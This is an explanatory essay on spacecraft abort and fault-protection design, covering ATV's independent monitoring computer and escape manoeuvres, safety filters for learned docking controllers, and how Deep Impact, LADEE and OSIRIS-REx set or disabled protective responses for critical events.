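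Jean-François Clervoy, an astronaut who advised the project, compared the MSU and its equipment to "a satellite inside a satellite". It had separate computers, software, batteries, sensors and thrusters. It shared only the propellant with the main system, so a fault in the propellant supply could have affected both. The second of the MSU's two computers monitored the first and could replace it, but disabled itself once the first had started a CAM, presumably so that the two could not give conflicting commands.

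A CAM would have ended the day's attempt even if the alarm was false. According to ESA's *Jules Verne ready to demonstrate critical manoeuvre*, the manoeuvre involved a complete computer reset, and controllers needed a couple of hours to bring the ship out of survival mode. An unnecessary CAM would therefore have wasted time and propellant but would not usually have ended the mission.

### Why the monitor was small

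ATV's computers held about a million lines of code, roughly half of them in the main computer. The MSU had 15,000 lines. Klaus Ludwig, ESA's software manager for ATV, said the MSU's code was kept small because "the smaller it is, the better you can test it".

The MSU could be small because its task was simpler than the main computer's. The main computer had to find the station, steer to a port a few centimetres at a time and manage the rest of the ship, while the MSU needed only its own estimate of position and speed, a set of limits and one manoeuvre for moving away from the station.

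ESA sorted software for human spaceflight into four categories. Category D covered ground software with no direct effect on the mission, and Category A covered software that was the last resort for saving the crew. The MSU's was the first software that ESA built to the Category A standard, which ESA describes in some detail:

- Engineers tested all of it on a computer like the one that would fly, under every condition they thought it might have to handle.
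- They analysed the calculations line by line to make sure that numerical errors could not build up.
- Rovsing, a Danish company, did its own tests, separately from the developer.
- Other tests had the sole aim of making the software fail.

The software also ran in fixed cycles of a tenth of a second. Within each cycle, all its parts worked from the same data, so the same inputs always produced the same result. This made it much easier to test than software whose behaviour depends on which task finishes first.

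About a dozen specialists worked from 2001 to March 2006 on the small program that could overrule the main computer's software. If they all worked on it full time, they produced roughly 250 lines of code per person per year. At that rate, the main computer's software would have taken about 2,000 person-years, so it made more sense to concentrate the effort on the smaller program.

This standard could show that the software enforced its limits correctly, but not that the limits were right. Bob Chesson, who led human spaceflight operations at ESA, told Spaceflight Now before the first docking that ground tests of the monitoring software had often triggered Escapes "even though nothing was wrong". The ship normally flew close to its limits, so a small disturbance could push it past them. Chesson did not expect an unneeded Escape during the docking, but would not rule one out.

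### Hold, Retreat, Escape and Abort

The station's crew could not steer ATV, but they could interrupt its approach. They had no window with a view of the ship, so they watched it on a video screen and used a Russian radar to check its distance and speed. ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control* lists four commands on their control panel:

- Hold stopped the ship where it was.
- Retreat sent it back to an earlier hold point.
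- Escape sent it away using the main system.
- Abort sent it away using the MSU.

If the ship was more than 20 m away, the crew's main job was to report problems to the ground, where controllers had more data and still had time to decide. Within 20 m, the crew were to send the Escape command themselves if the ship left its funnel or its safety system malfunctioned. Abort was for a complete failure of the main computers or the equipment they used to fly the ship. The flight director in Toulouse could also stop the approach, even if the crew saw nothing wrong.

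According to ESA, ATV met its safety requirements without relying on the crew. The agency included them in case the engineers had overlooked some kind of failure. This seems a good use of people, since an astronaut may notice that a ship is behaving strangely before it crosses any preset limit, though it works only if the crew has time to react.

Chesson told Spaceflight Now that the crew could send an abort command only until the cargo ship was about a metre from the port. After that, its thruster exhaust could damage the station, and an emergency burn might do more harm than good. The cutoff also allowed for the crew's reaction time.

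### Why a ship that brakes ends up in front

ATV approached the station from behind, so the obvious way to leave was to push itself backwards. This moves the ship away at first, but it also slows the ship down, which drops it into a lower orbit. There it circles Earth faster than the station, so it passes underneath and pulls ahead.

For a short braking burn close to the station, two formulas describe the path:

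drift ahead per orbit = 3 × orbital period × delta-v

greatest depth below the station = 2 × orbital period × delta-v ÷ π

If an orbit takes 5,560 seconds, or about 93 minutes, a braking burn of 1 m/s makes the ship drift ahead by 3 × 5,560 × 1 = 16,680 m per orbit, or about 17 km. The ship is 1.3 km below the station when it passes directly under it. It reaches its greatest depth, about 3.5 km, after half an orbit, when it is already 8 km in front of the station.

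The distances grow in proportion to the burn. De Pasquale reports that when controllers tested ATV's CAM in March 2008, it slowed the ship by 5.5 m/s. The table compares the two burns, ignoring air resistance.

| Time after burn | Position after a 1 m/s burn | Position after a 5.5 m/s burn |
|---|---|---|
| 11 min | 0.4 km behind, 0.4 km below | 2.3 km behind, 2.4 km below |
| 19 min | 1.3 km directly below | 6.9 km directly below |
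| 46 min | 8.3 km ahead, 3.5 km below | 46 km ahead, 19 km below |
| 93 min | 17 km ahead, same height | 92 km ahead, same height |

Both paths are passively safe, because the ship is farther ahead each time it climbs back to the station's height.

The smaller burn would leave little margin, though. The ellipsoid extends 1 km below the station, so a ship passing 1.3 km below would clear it by less than 300 m. If the burn were weak or badly aimed, the ship might not clear it at all. With 5.5 m/s, the ship would leave the ellipsoid about seven minutes after the burn began, well within the 90 minutes allowed, and stay out.

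The CAM's reported speed change of 5.5 m/s is also consistent with the ship's thrusters. ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre* (2008) reports a 200-second burn. Changing the speed of a 20-tonne ship by 5.5 m/s in that time takes an average force of 550 newtons. ATV had thrusters of 220 and 490 newtons, so a few of them would have been enough. The direction also makes sense, because ATV docked at the back of the station and a braking burn pushed it straight away.

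The same orbital mechanics protected ATV for part of its approach. It closed from 249 m to 19 m at an average of about 18 cm/s. If its engines had failed at that speed near the start, its forward motion would have carried it into a slightly higher, slower orbit, and it would have gained only about 76 m on the station before falling back. But from 11 m away at 7 cm/s, a ship without engines would have hit the station in less than three minutes. In the last few tens of metres, ATV depended on being able to fire a CAM.

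Even a ship waiting at a hold point could drift into the station. A ship 250 m behind the station with a backward speed error of 1 cm/s would drift forward by 167 m per orbit. After an orbit and a half, it would pass 35 m below the station's centre and could hit part of the structure. A ship therefore needed working navigation and thrusters to stay at a hold point, so Hold was a poor response to a failure of either.

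### Leaving after a failed capture

The normal abort burns were designed for a ship that had not touched the station. Bergez and colleagues also planned for the case where the port caught the tip of ATV's docking probe but could not lock the ship in place.

The station switched off its attitude control at first contact to avoid straining the joint. If the docking then stalled, the station and the ATV cargo ship would slowly turn together. In 1,000 simulations, the station could end up facing any direction within 110 minutes, so the ship's antenna might point away from the relay satellites. On average, controllers in Toulouse could communicate with the ship for 48 per cent of that time, and in the worst cases not at all.

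The engineers therefore stored a departure plan on ATV for the crew to start. It required two separate commands so that nobody could start it by accident. Small explosive charges would cut the ship free, leaving its probe in the port, and the ship would back away at 2 m/s, whichever way it was facing.

A single push could be dangerous because a ship that left sideways, at right angles to its orbit, would swing out and come back to the station after 45 to 50 minutes. ATV would therefore make a second burn of 2 m/s after 21 minutes, either along or against its direction of travel. The software would choose whichever direction added to the first push. The ship would then drift steadily away from the station.

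After the initial departure, none of the 1,000 simulated ships came within 1,330 m of the station; the minimum allowed distance was 1,000 m. This is good evidence that the plan worked, although 1,000 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. Once the ship had separated, the software would block the crew's other emergency commands, because the burns they triggered could be dangerous when the ship was facing an unexpected direction.

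### Docking compared with capture by a robotic arm

Russia's Progress also docks automatically, but if the approach goes wrong, an astronaut on the station can take over and steer it by remote control, according to ESA. This may save the docking, but it requires piloting skill, a good view and enough time, whereas ATV's crew only had to recognise trouble and press the right button.

Instead of docking, Japan's HTV stopped 10 m from the station, where the crew switched off its thrusters and the station's robotic arm grabbed it, according to JAXA's *HTV-1 Mission Press Kit* (2009). The ship approached from below and paused at 300 m and 30 m. At the 300 m stop, it turned around to be ready for an emergency departure.

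HTV followed the same path on every flight. Hotta, Yamanaka and colleagues explain in *H-II Transfer Vehicle Trajectory Planning and Flight Operation Results* that planners chose this path so that a ship drifting without control after an abort would still meet the 24-hour rule. The onboard software calculated each burn, and controllers in Tsukuba compared it with the plan before sending a "Go". Using one path let engineers study its dangers thoroughly and controllers practise the same timeline.

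Like ATV, HTV had to be able to leave by itself. *Rendezvous Technique of HTV and Evaluation of On-orbit Results* (Uematsu, Kasai and Ueda, 2011) reports that HTV could abort automatically even after a catastrophic failure. The vehicle had an abort control unit, and the crew's panel had buttons for Hold, Retreat, Abort and Free Drift.

Free Drift switched off the thrusters for capture, because firing them while the arm held the ship could damage the arm or the station. This also left the ship unable to abort just before contact, although by then it was almost motionless and 10 m away.

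The arm then had to grab the ship quickly. Reesman and Rogers report that the part the arm grabs must stay within a roughly 30 cm sphere for up to two minutes. A drifting ship 10 m below the station's centre of mass sinks by about 28 cm in that time because it is in a slightly lower orbit. This drift makes the arm operator's job harder but improves safety, since it takes the ship away from the station.

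The American cargo ships have used both methods. Lane lists SpaceX's first Dragon and Orbital's Cygnus as ships the arm captures, each with a company-run control centre and a team in Houston that could send backup commands. A newer Dragon has docked by itself since December 2020, while Cygnus still relies on the arm. Japan's HTV-X, which succeeded HTV and first reached the station in October 2025, also relies on the arm.

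| Ship | How it makes contact | People who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| ATV | Docks by itself | Crew; Toulouse |
| Progress | Docks by itself | Crew, who can also steer it; Moscow |
| HTV | Arm captures it | Crew; Tsukuba |
| First Dragon, Cygnus | Arm captures it | Crew; company controllers, with Houston as backup |

Retrying a failed docking matters more when the ship carries people. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017) requires both the spacecraft and Houston to approve the final approach. If docking fails, the ship backs away a short distance and tries again. If that fails too, it leaves on a collision-free path and tries once more the next day before returning to Earth.

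### Monitors for learned controllers

Recent research applies the idea behind the MSU to the harder problem of supervising a neural network. A network can learn to dock by practising in simulation or imitating another controller, but engineers cannot inspect what it has learned line by line. Run-time assurance puts a simpler monitor between the network and the thrusters. The monitor checks each command before the ship carries it out, and changes or replaces any that would break a safety rule.

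*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a simulated docking in which the target has a keep-out sphere with a radius of 5 m and the docking point is 3 m outside it. The ship starts 40 to 110 m away on the opposite side, so a straight path would go through the sphere. A learned controller proposes the thrust, and a filter changes it only as much as needed to keep the ship outside the sphere.

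The filter uses a control barrier function, a measure of how far the ship is from breaking the rule. A common version limits how quickly this margin may shrink:

margin after the next step ≥ (1 − γ) × margin now

Engineers choose γ, a number between 0 and 1. If the margin is the distance to the sphere and γ is 0.1, a ship 10 m from the sphere may move at most 1 m closer in the next step, and a ship 1 m away may move at most 10 cm closer, so the ship must slow down as it approaches. The rule assumes that the thrusters can slow it down in time, which depends on the ship's mass and the strength of its engines. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) describes work on filters that adapt to limited thrust and to properties of the ship that the software cannot measure directly.

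A filter like this can prevent a collision but doesn't ensure that the ship docks. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* calls its filter "a soft assurance, not a guarantee", because a bad enough controller can still miss the dock. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) aims to both avoid collisions and reach the dock. It trains a network to estimate the positions, speeds and orientations from which a ship can reach the port without hitting anything, then uses those estimates to steer. It still includes a safety filter, which intervenes only when necessary.

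The survey notes that comparisons of systems should account for how often the monitor intervenes. If it changes most of the commands, a safe docking is little evidence of how well the learned controller works. Some of the work has gone beyond computer simulations. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* (2025) cites a demonstration in which drones stood in for spacecraft, and a study of how long such controllers and monitors take to run on space processors.

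Unlike the MSU, these filters make small corrections and let the approach continue, so they have to keep working until the ship docks or leaves. The MSU needed to work for only one burn, after which the ship's orbit kept it away from the station. A filter that holds a ship just outside the keep-out sphere protects the station only while the thrusters work. If the filter uses the same sensors as the learned controller, a sensor error can give both the wrong position, which is why the MSU had its own sensors. A cargo ship with a learned controller could use a filter to correct ordinary mistakes and an independent computer to send the ship away if the filter failed.

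## Turning protective responses off when there is no second attempt

An abort is useful only if the spacecraft can wait somewhere safe and try again later. A cargo ship near the space station usually can. So could Juno, a NASA probe orbiting Jupiter, when it put itself into safe mode before a close pass over the planet in October 2016. Safe mode turned off the instruments, so Juno lost the science from that pass. But each orbit took only 53.4 days, and JPL's *Juno Spacecraft in Safe Mode for Latest Jupiter Flyby* gives 11 December as the date of the next pass.

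Hayden and Tumer (2005), in *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events*, distinguish "hard" critical events, whose failure is irreversible, from "soft" ones, which leave room for recovery. Deep Impact's encounter with Tempel 1 was a hard event because there would be no second pass. If the companion spacecraft had entered safe mode, it might have survived, but it would have flown past the comet without taking pictures. In safe mode, the impactor would have kept going and either hit or missed the comet, much as a rover descending to Mars reaches the surface whatever its software does.

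For most of a mission, according to JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), fault protection should put the spacecraft in a safe state that it can maintain for about two weeks. During a critical event, fault protection's main purpose is to complete the event, and the spacecraft's safety comes second. Deep Impact's team planned its pictures with the same priorities. Dust might have destroyed the flyby spacecraft at its closest approach to the comet, so the team arranged for the most important pictures to reach Earth before then.

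It may seem odd to respond to such high stakes by turning protection off. But a protective response can itself ruin the event. Roughly speaking, a response is worth keeping if

chance of a real fault × chance that the response saves the event > chance of an unnecessary response × chance that it ruins the event

As the event gets closer, a response has less time to finish, so the left side shrinks. The right side tends to grow because any interruption is more likely to disrupt something essential.

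### How Deep Impact's team removed protection in steps

Wissler and colleagues, whose account mainly concerns the companion spacecraft, describe three stages.

| Stage | What the team changed | What could still act |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the critical encounter phase | Added recovery for the instruments, pointing and main antenna | Nearly everything used during cruise |
| 2 hours before impact | Disabled safe mode | Hardware swaps and other system-level responses |
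| 7 minutes before impact | Disabled all system-level responses | Low-level hardware protection and processor reboots |

The team disabled safe mode because the spacecraft could not have recovered from it in time. A spacecraft in safe mode waits for instructions from controllers, who could have exchanged messages with it at most eight times in two hours. In that time, they would have had to find the fault, restore the cameras and restart the encounter. Safe mode had almost no chance of saving the encounter, so even a small risk of a false alarm justified disabling it.

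Hardware swaps stayed available for longer because software can make them without waiting for a response from Earth. The exception was a switch to the companion's backup computer, which needed help from the ground and would probably have lost the pictures if made late in the two hours.

Wissler and colleagues say that the general aim was to keep fault protection from interfering, but they give no specific reason for the seven-minute mark. The timing makes sense, though, because by then the impactor had finished its last targeting burn and would have hit the comet even if its computer had failed. The companion only had to keep its cameras on the comet and take pictures at the right moment, and a response that restarted a device could have spoiled both. Controllers could not have helped, because news of a fault at that point would have reached Earth after the collision.

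Leaving processor reboots enabled was an easier choice. A frozen computer can't take pictures, so restarting it has little downside. JPL now requires in its spacecraft design principles that critical events be able to survive a processor reset.

### Restarting the sequence after a fault

After a reboot or a hardware swap, a spacecraft normally waits for instructions, which is not much use when there is no second attempt. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* explains that the spacecraft does not restart an ordinary sequence of commands that a fault response has cancelled, but a critical sequence waits for the response to finish and then continues.

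Deep Impact's software did this with a feature called mark and rollback. It worked as follows:

1. Each command in the master sequence was a "mark", a point from which the sequence could restart.
2. If a fault interrupted the sequence, the software dealt with the fault and then rolled back to the latest mark.
3. Each command could have a timeout window. If the window had closed by the time the fault was fixed, the software skipped that command and waited for the next one.
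4. Once the next command had run, the software could not go back to the earlier one.

The timeouts were necessary because the master sequence ran on a fixed schedule. The comet encounter would happen on time even if the spacecraft had fallen behind, so finishing an old task could mean missing a more important one. A timeout also kept the software from repeating a failing step indefinitely.

Most commands in the master sequence started shorter sequences that did the detailed work, so the choice of marks determined how much the spacecraft would repeat after a fault. The team put marks at the end of important events, such as the release of the impactor, so that the spacecraft would complete one task before moving on to the next.

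The release needed particular care because the companion was also on a collision course with the comet. Twelve minutes after letting go of the impactor, it had to fire its thrusters to slow down by 101 m/s and miss. The team split this sequence into short pieces: turning to the right orientation, disconnecting the cables, releasing the impactor, turning again and firing the thrusters. If a fault occurred during the second turn, for example, the companion could resume from there without trying to release an impactor that had already gone.

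The impactor had a similar master sequence. Kubitschek shows it with several rollback points and a timeout of 24 hours, about as long as the impactor's whole flight. The commands to steady the impactor after release depended on it detecting the separation, not on a set time. If the release had been late, the impactor could have skipped the expired steps and caught up, as long as this happened at least three hours before impact.

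### The alarm at separation

Fault protection raised an alarm during the encounter when the impactor separated, because the companion's software found that the spacecraft was pointing too far from its intended direction. The team had responses disabled at that point, so none ran.

In Deep Impact's fault protection, monitors turned signs of a fault into "symptoms", the software grouped symptoms into alarms, and alarms led to responses (Barltrop and Kan, 2005, *How Much Fault Protection is Enough*). Controllers could therefore still see a symptom when the response to it was turned off.

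Wissler and colleagues traced the pointing error to a change in when the spacecraft turned its attitude control back on after separation, not to a malfunction. The alarm had not gone off in testing because the team's test bench did not simulate the separation accurately enough.

This is good evidence that a healthy spacecraft can set off its own fault protection, and that a long test programme can miss the problem. It also suggests that false alarms may be most common at separation, when they would do the most harm. Separation changes a spacecraft's mass and gives it a push, and engineers cannot fully reproduce these effects on the ground.

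But the case does not show that disabling responses saved the mission. Wissler and colleagues call it fortunate that no response ran, but do not say what one would have done. A short interruption might not have mattered much. The slow-down burn gave the companion about 14 minutes between the impact and its own closest approach. Delaying the burn by an hour would have shortened this interval by about 4 per cent, or 35 seconds. That is more than the planned tolerance of 20 seconds, but the companion would still have observed the impact and most of what followed. A long stay in safe mode would have been much worse.

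We also can't infer from one alarm how often false alarms occur in critical events, or whether they outnumber real faults.

Fault protection more clearly harmed NEAR, a probe sent to the asteroid Eros. According to Hayden and Tumer, it aborted the burn meant to put the probe into orbit because the engine's normal start-up exceeded a safety limit that engineers had set too low. The script for handling the abort lacked a command, and the probe tumbled and wasted fuel.

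### A burn into lunar orbit

LADEE, a small NASA probe that studied the Moon's thin atmosphere and dust, faced a similar problem on 6 October 2013. It had to fire its main engine for about four minutes to let the Moon's gravity capture it. A late burn would have taken more propellant and left less for science. Cannon, Berg and colleagues estimate in *LADEE Preparations for Contingency Operations for the Lunar Orbit Insertion Maneuver* that a 5-minute delay would still have allowed most of the science, that a 15-minute delay would have allowed only the minimum, and that after 20 minutes the mission would not have been worth flying.

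LADEE's normal response to a fault was safe mode, which would have turned it away from the direction needed for the burn. The team therefore set most automatic responses to "report only", so that a fault would produce a message on the operators' screens and nothing else. It also made more specific changes:

- The software normally gave up on a burn if the spacecraft pointed more than 10 degrees off course. The team raised this limit to 180 degrees, the largest error possible, so it could never stop the burn.
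- The software normally closed valves if a small thruster seemed to be leaking. The team disabled this.
- After a reboot, the spacecraft normally went into safe mode. For the burn, it would instead switch on its equipment and turn to the burn direction, and the ground could then command the engine to fire.

The team judged each response by its effect on the burn, and it also made one response stronger. If the software that estimated the spacecraft's orientation stopped working, LADEE would normally only report the failure. During the burn, it would reboot the processor, because without an orientation estimate the burn might fail.

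Unlike Deep Impact, LADEE was close enough for people to take over much of the work, because a signal from the Moon takes just over a second to arrive. Before the burn, the spacecraft passed behind the Moon and lost contact, then reappeared about five minutes before the engine was due to fire. Operators would then watch five separate indicators that the burn was under way. They would step in only if at least four showed a failure, because interrupting a good burn could have been disastrous.

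Suppose each signal has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that four or more falsely indicate a failure is about 1 in 20 million. However, operators might miss a real failure if two signals wrongly looked normal, which would happen about once in 1,000 failures. Real signals may share a cause of error, so the true error rates would be higher, but the rule is clearly biased towards letting the burn continue.

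Hayden and Tumer blame the loss of Mars Polar Lander on a decision based on a single signal. A sensor falsely indicated touchdown as the legs unfolded, and the computer shut off the engine about 40 m above the ground without checking the altitude.

### What if the fault is real?

JPL warns that operating a spacecraft without fault protection increases the risk that a single failure will end the mission. In the same guidance, it recommends, as a goal, keeping protection enabled for the whole flight to reduce the risk of having the wrong settings. But it allows teams to disable responses during critical events to limit the damage from false alarms.

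LADEE was most vulnerable behind the Moon. If a thruster had leaked there, the spacecraft could have started spinning, and neither its software nor its operators would have been ready to close the valve. Cannon and colleagues acknowledge that success during this period depended mainly on the robustness of some redundant systems, and LADEE had few of those.

The teams replaced the general responses with plans made for the event. If Deep Impact's impactor had developed a problem before release, the team could have delayed the release from 24 hours before impact to 10. If the two spacecraft had failed to separate, they would have carried out the encounter joined together. For LADEE, engineers listed the few faults that could stop the burn and planned to apply every remedy at once: stop the sequence, reset a circuit breaker, restart the valve electronics, switch to a spare coil in the engine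 and command the burn again. Operators could do this within a few minutes because they would not have to work out which fault had occurred.

LADEE's team also reduced the risk of leaving the wrong settings in place by putting the special reboot instructions in a separate copy of the software, which it planned to discard after the burn. A mistake in that copy could have done harm only briefly, while one in the normal copy might have gone unnoticed until a reboot months later.

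The case for turning protective responses off is convincing for safe mode. If recovering from safe mode takes longer than the time left, entering it cannot save the event, however likely a real fault is. The case is weaker for responses that work in seconds, such as closing a leaking valve. For these, the choice depends on whether leaks or false leak alarms are more likely, and Cannon and colleagues do not give figures for either. LADEE's burn went smoothly, so the flight did not test the team's contingency plans.

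### A release that people could still refuse

OSIRIS-REx could repeat its sampling attempt, but not the release of its sample capsule on 24 September 2023. According to Burns and Lauretta, the release was the only event in the mission tied to one precise moment. The capsule could not steer, so the moment of release determined where it would land. If the spacecraft had failed to release the capsule, it would have carried the sample into an orbit much closer to the Sun than its designers had intended. That would have delayed the sample's return and might have prevented it.

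Even so, the team kept the option of not releasing the capsule, because a capsule on the wrong path could have endangered people on the ground, and no asteroid sample would have justified that. The spacecraft released the capsule four hours before atmospheric entry, when it was closer to Earth than the Moon is, so the signal delay was short enough for people to make the decision.

The team set the criteria for releasing the capsule beforehand. They would release it if the spacecraft was able to do so and the predicted landing point was inside an agreed area of a military test range in Utah. Scientific value was not a criterion, which made the decision much simpler than choosing a sampling site.

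The agreed area was smaller than the team had expected. In 2006, the range had allowed NASA's Stardust capsule to land almost anywhere under its restricted airspace, except in populated or sensitive places, but the rules had since become stricter. The OSIRIS-REx team therefore had to show that, in a variety of atmospheric conditions, an acceptable release would lead to a landing inside the smaller area. The exceptions were extreme cases, such as a missed burn earlier in the approach, which the team could rule out in the days before release.

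This extra work made the final decision easier. At about 2 a.m. local time, the team only had to check the spacecraft's health and the latest predicted landing area. Both were fine. The spacecraft released the capsule, then fired its thrusters to avoid hitting Earth.

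## How the abort threshold was set in advance

When OSIRIS-REx was 5 m above Bennu, its software compared the probability of unsafe contact with a limit that people had chosen beforehand. Deep Impact's 95 per cent rule for impact sites and the edges of ATV's approach funnel were also set in advance. The OSIRIS-REx team published the most detail about how it chose its limit and how the resulting abort risk affected its choice of sampling site.

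### Mapping the places where contact could cause damage

Before the spacecraft reached Bennu, the team worried mostly about the sampling head at the end of its arm. In *Overcoming the Challenges Associated with Image-based Mapping of Small Bodies*, DellaGiustina, Bennett and colleagues (2018) count any object at least 21 cm across as a hazard, because it could block the head's opening. They also report that the mission required a sampling site to offer a 99 per cent probability that the spacecraft would stay safe during sampling, and at least an 80 per cent chance of collecting 60 g or more on each attempt.

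Bennu's boulders endangered the rest of the spacecraft too. According to Burns and Lauretta, engineers modelled contact with various surfaces and found that the spacecraft could tip by up to 25 degrees before backing away. A tip that large lowers one side by at least 42 cm for every metre that side sticks out. If the spacecraft then backs away along its tilted axis, it moves 47 cm sideways for every metre it climbs. It could therefore hit a boulder that its arm had missed.

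The team relaxed its safety limit on the slope of the ground and instead mapped the places where contact could lead to a collision. It worked roughly as follows:

1. It built a three-dimensional model of the ground at each candidate site. NASA explains that the team combined the pictures in its navigation catalogue with measurements from a laser altimeter.
2. It divided the model into small flat pieces called facets. It marked a facet as hazardous if a spacecraft that touched there and tipped by up to 25 degrees could hit a boulder or a hill.
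3. It ran the onboard test for every facet. It supposed that the software had predicted contact there, with a 3-sigma uncertainty of 1.27 m, and calculated the probability of touching a hazardous facet.

Berry and colleagues then coloured each facet according to whether it was hazardous and whether a prediction of contact there would trigger a wave-off.

| Colour | Hazardous to touch? | Wave-off if the software predicts contact there? |
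|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | Yes |
| Yellow | No, but close to a hazard | Yes |
| Green | No | No |
| Pink | Yes, but the hazard is very small | No |

If the software's predictions were always right, every wave-off over a yellow facet would be a false abort, and every contact with a pink facet would be a missed abort. The team could therefore see on the map where each kind of mistake would happen. A stricter limit turned some green facets yellow and some pink facets red.

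### What the 0.5 per cent referred to

Burns and Lauretta describe the maps as using a 0.5 per cent threshold for the likelihood of spacecraft damage. Berry and colleagues, who ran the simulations, explain that this was the total probability of unsafe contact over all the places where the spacecraft might come down at a site. It was not the limit above which the software would wave off. The requirement allowed a total of 1 per cent, and they chose half of that to leave some margin. They then worked backwards to find the onboard limit that would produce this total at each site, but they do not give those limits.

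The two readings can differ a lot. Suppose 95 of every 100 possible descents lead to completely safe ground, and the other five each carry a 10 per cent risk of damage. The total risk is then 0.5 per cent even if the software lets all 100 continue, so an onboard limit of 10 per cent would be strict enough for this site. The onboard limit can be far above the total if most descents carry almost no risk, but it cannot be much below it, because the total is an average over descents and an average cannot exceed its largest value.

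Berry and colleagues calculated the chance of a successful contact at each site like this:

chance of success = 1 − chance of a wave-off − chance of unsafe contact

At Nightingale, the estimated chance of a wave-off was less than 8 per cent, and the chance of success, meaning a safe touch whether or not the spacecraft collected anything, was at least 91.5 per cent. At another site, Osprey, a wave-off was about a tenth as likely, and the chance of success was about 98.7 per cent.

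Osprey's advantage came partly from better aiming. Berry and colleagues expected a 3-sigma position error of 5.7 m there, compared with 8.1 m at Nightingale, so the spacecraft was less likely to stray toward the boulders.

### More sample or a surer touch

The team had started with 50 candidate regions. *Assessing the Sampleability of Bennu's Surface* (Walsh, Bierhaus and colleagues, 2022) describes how scientists searched 3,385 small pictures for smooth ground. They found slightly more in the north, but everyone had seen the northern pictures first, so the team wondered whether fatigue explained the difference. A machine-learning program trained on 36 labelled pictures found three more regions and a more even spread between north and south. Closer study reduced the list to 16 regions, then four, and finally Nightingale and Osprey.

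Nightingale had more fine material. The images available when the team chose a site could not show grains of about 2 cm or smaller, which the sampling head was designed to collect, so the team mapped the visible rocks and treated the ground between them as probably finer. Walsh and colleagues scored each site by the share of its ground with no visible rocks of 16 cm or more, giving more weight to flat ground and to the places where the spacecraft was most likely to land. Nightingale scored 69.8 per cent and Osprey 58.5 per cent.

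After the choice, the spacecraft flew closer and took sharper pictures, which Walsh and colleagues used to predict the sample's mass under different assumptions about how easily the grains would move and whether the ground contained grains too small to see. The table gives the expected mass around the target point and the share of each site where they predicted at least 60 g.

| Assumptions | Nightingale | Osprey |
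|---|---|---|
| Grains move poorly; visible grains only | 26.7 g; 13.8% | 27 g; 15.9% |
| Grains move easily; visible grains only | 105.3 g; 62.2% | 84.3 g; 60.7% |
| Grains move poorly; unseen grains included | 81.7 g; 64.1% | 54.7 g; 46.8% |
| Grains move easily; unseen grains included | 181.5 g; 82.3% | 121.7 g; 78.7% |

Nightingale has the higher expected mass in three of the four rows, but the assumptions matter much more than the site, moving Nightingale's expected mass from 27 g to 182 g. Nightingale reaches the required 80 per cent only under the most favourable assumptions, and Osprey just misses it.

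The mission's planning board was split, but the majority preferred Nightingale because a first contact there was more likely to yield enough material, and they accepted a higher chance of a wave-off. According to Burns and Lauretta, several problems made it important to avoid a contact that collected too little. Pictures of the head could show only part of the sample, because a mesh covered it. Nobody had tried the planned weighing method on a real sample. A contact would also probably disturb the surface features that NFT needed, so the next attempt would have to be at the other site.

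The minority preferred Osprey because they thought any attempt that reached the surface would probably collect enough sample, whatever the maps of fine material showed. The predictions depended on assumptions about Bennu's surface that nobody could confirm from a distance. Anyone who distrusted the predictions would see little difference between the sites, except that the first attempt was more likely to touch the surface at Osprey. Berry and colleagues add that touching the surface was the mission's minimum criterion for success.

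The later predictions make the choice look close. Under the most favourable assumptions, the chance of both touching the surface and getting 60 g on the first attempt was about 76 per cent at Nightingale (0.92 × 82.3) and 78 per cent at Osprey (0.99 × 78.7). This comparison slightly understates Nightingale's chance, because the probability of a wave-off there was *less than* 8 per cent and its fine material was concentrated near the target. Still, the small difference suggests that the majority's best argument was about the type of failure. The team would know immediately after a wave-off that it had no sample and needed to try again, whereas after a poor contact it might have to decide whether to leave Bennu with a sample of unknown size.

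The flight did not settle the disagreement. The spacecraft collected plenty of material at Nightingale, as the majority had hoped. But the head sank 48.8 cm into the ground, according to *The science from asteroid sample return missions* (2026), and ground that loose might have supplied enough material even at an ordinary site. Nobody knows whether the ground at Osprey would have behaved the same way.

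### Who had to agree

Before launch, the mission's leaders had identified four "operational key decision points":

- choosing the sampling site;
- approving the rehearsals and the sampling attempt;
- storing the sample in its capsule;
- releasing the capsule at Earth.

Lauretta, the principal investigator, was responsible for the mission's science, budget and schedule, and Burns, the project manager, for the safety of the spacecraft. The planning board could only make recommendations to them. At each of the four points, they also needed the agreement of NASA's Associate Administrator for the Science Mission Directorate, who was in charge of the agency's science missions.

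Both men chose Nightingale, and the Associate Administrator agreed after a briefing on each site's pros and cons. *X Marks the Spot* (Enos, 2019) reported the decision that December. Burns and Lauretta later wrote that preparing the case was probably as valuable as getting the agreement, because repeated reviews had tested the data and the reasoning. They were judging their own process, but the claim is plausible. The Associate Administrator knew before agreeing that an abort was more likely at Nightingale, so one would not have been a surprise.

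The team set another numerical limit, a reading of 80 g, for storing the sample. It would lean toward storing the sample if there was more than a 90 per cent chance that the head held over the required 60 g. The planned weighing had a 3-sigma error of 45 g, or 15 g for one sigma. A reading of 80 g would therefore be 1.33 sigma above the requirement, giving a probability of about 91 per cent.

The team cancelled the weighing when the head leaked, so it never used this limit. The limit was based on the assumption that measuring the sample would be harmless.

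Some decisions were not on the list. In early 2019, the team discovered that Bennu was throwing small particles into space, and had to decide quickly whether the spacecraft could stay in orbit. Leaving would have seriously delayed the search for a site. The team used the spacecraft's pictures to estimate how many particles there were and how much energy they carried, concluded that the risk was small, and kept the spacecraft in orbit.

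### Weighing damage against a lost attempt

A wave-off would have been a setback, but the mission could have continued. The spacecraft released its nitrogen only after touching the surface, so a wave-off at 5 m would have left enough for all three attempts. The main drawback was that thruster exhaust might have made Nightingale unusable. Walsh and colleagues write that the team would have needed significant time and resources to plan an attempt at another site. Damage to the spacecraft could have left the mission with no sample and no further attempts.

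This suggests a simple rule. If the spacecraft continues, the expected loss is the probability of damage multiplied by the loss that damage would cause. If it aborts, it pays the cost of an abort for certain. It should therefore abort when

probability of damage × loss from damage > cost of an abort

Dividing both sides by the loss from damage gives the threshold:

abort threshold = cost of an abort ÷ loss from damage

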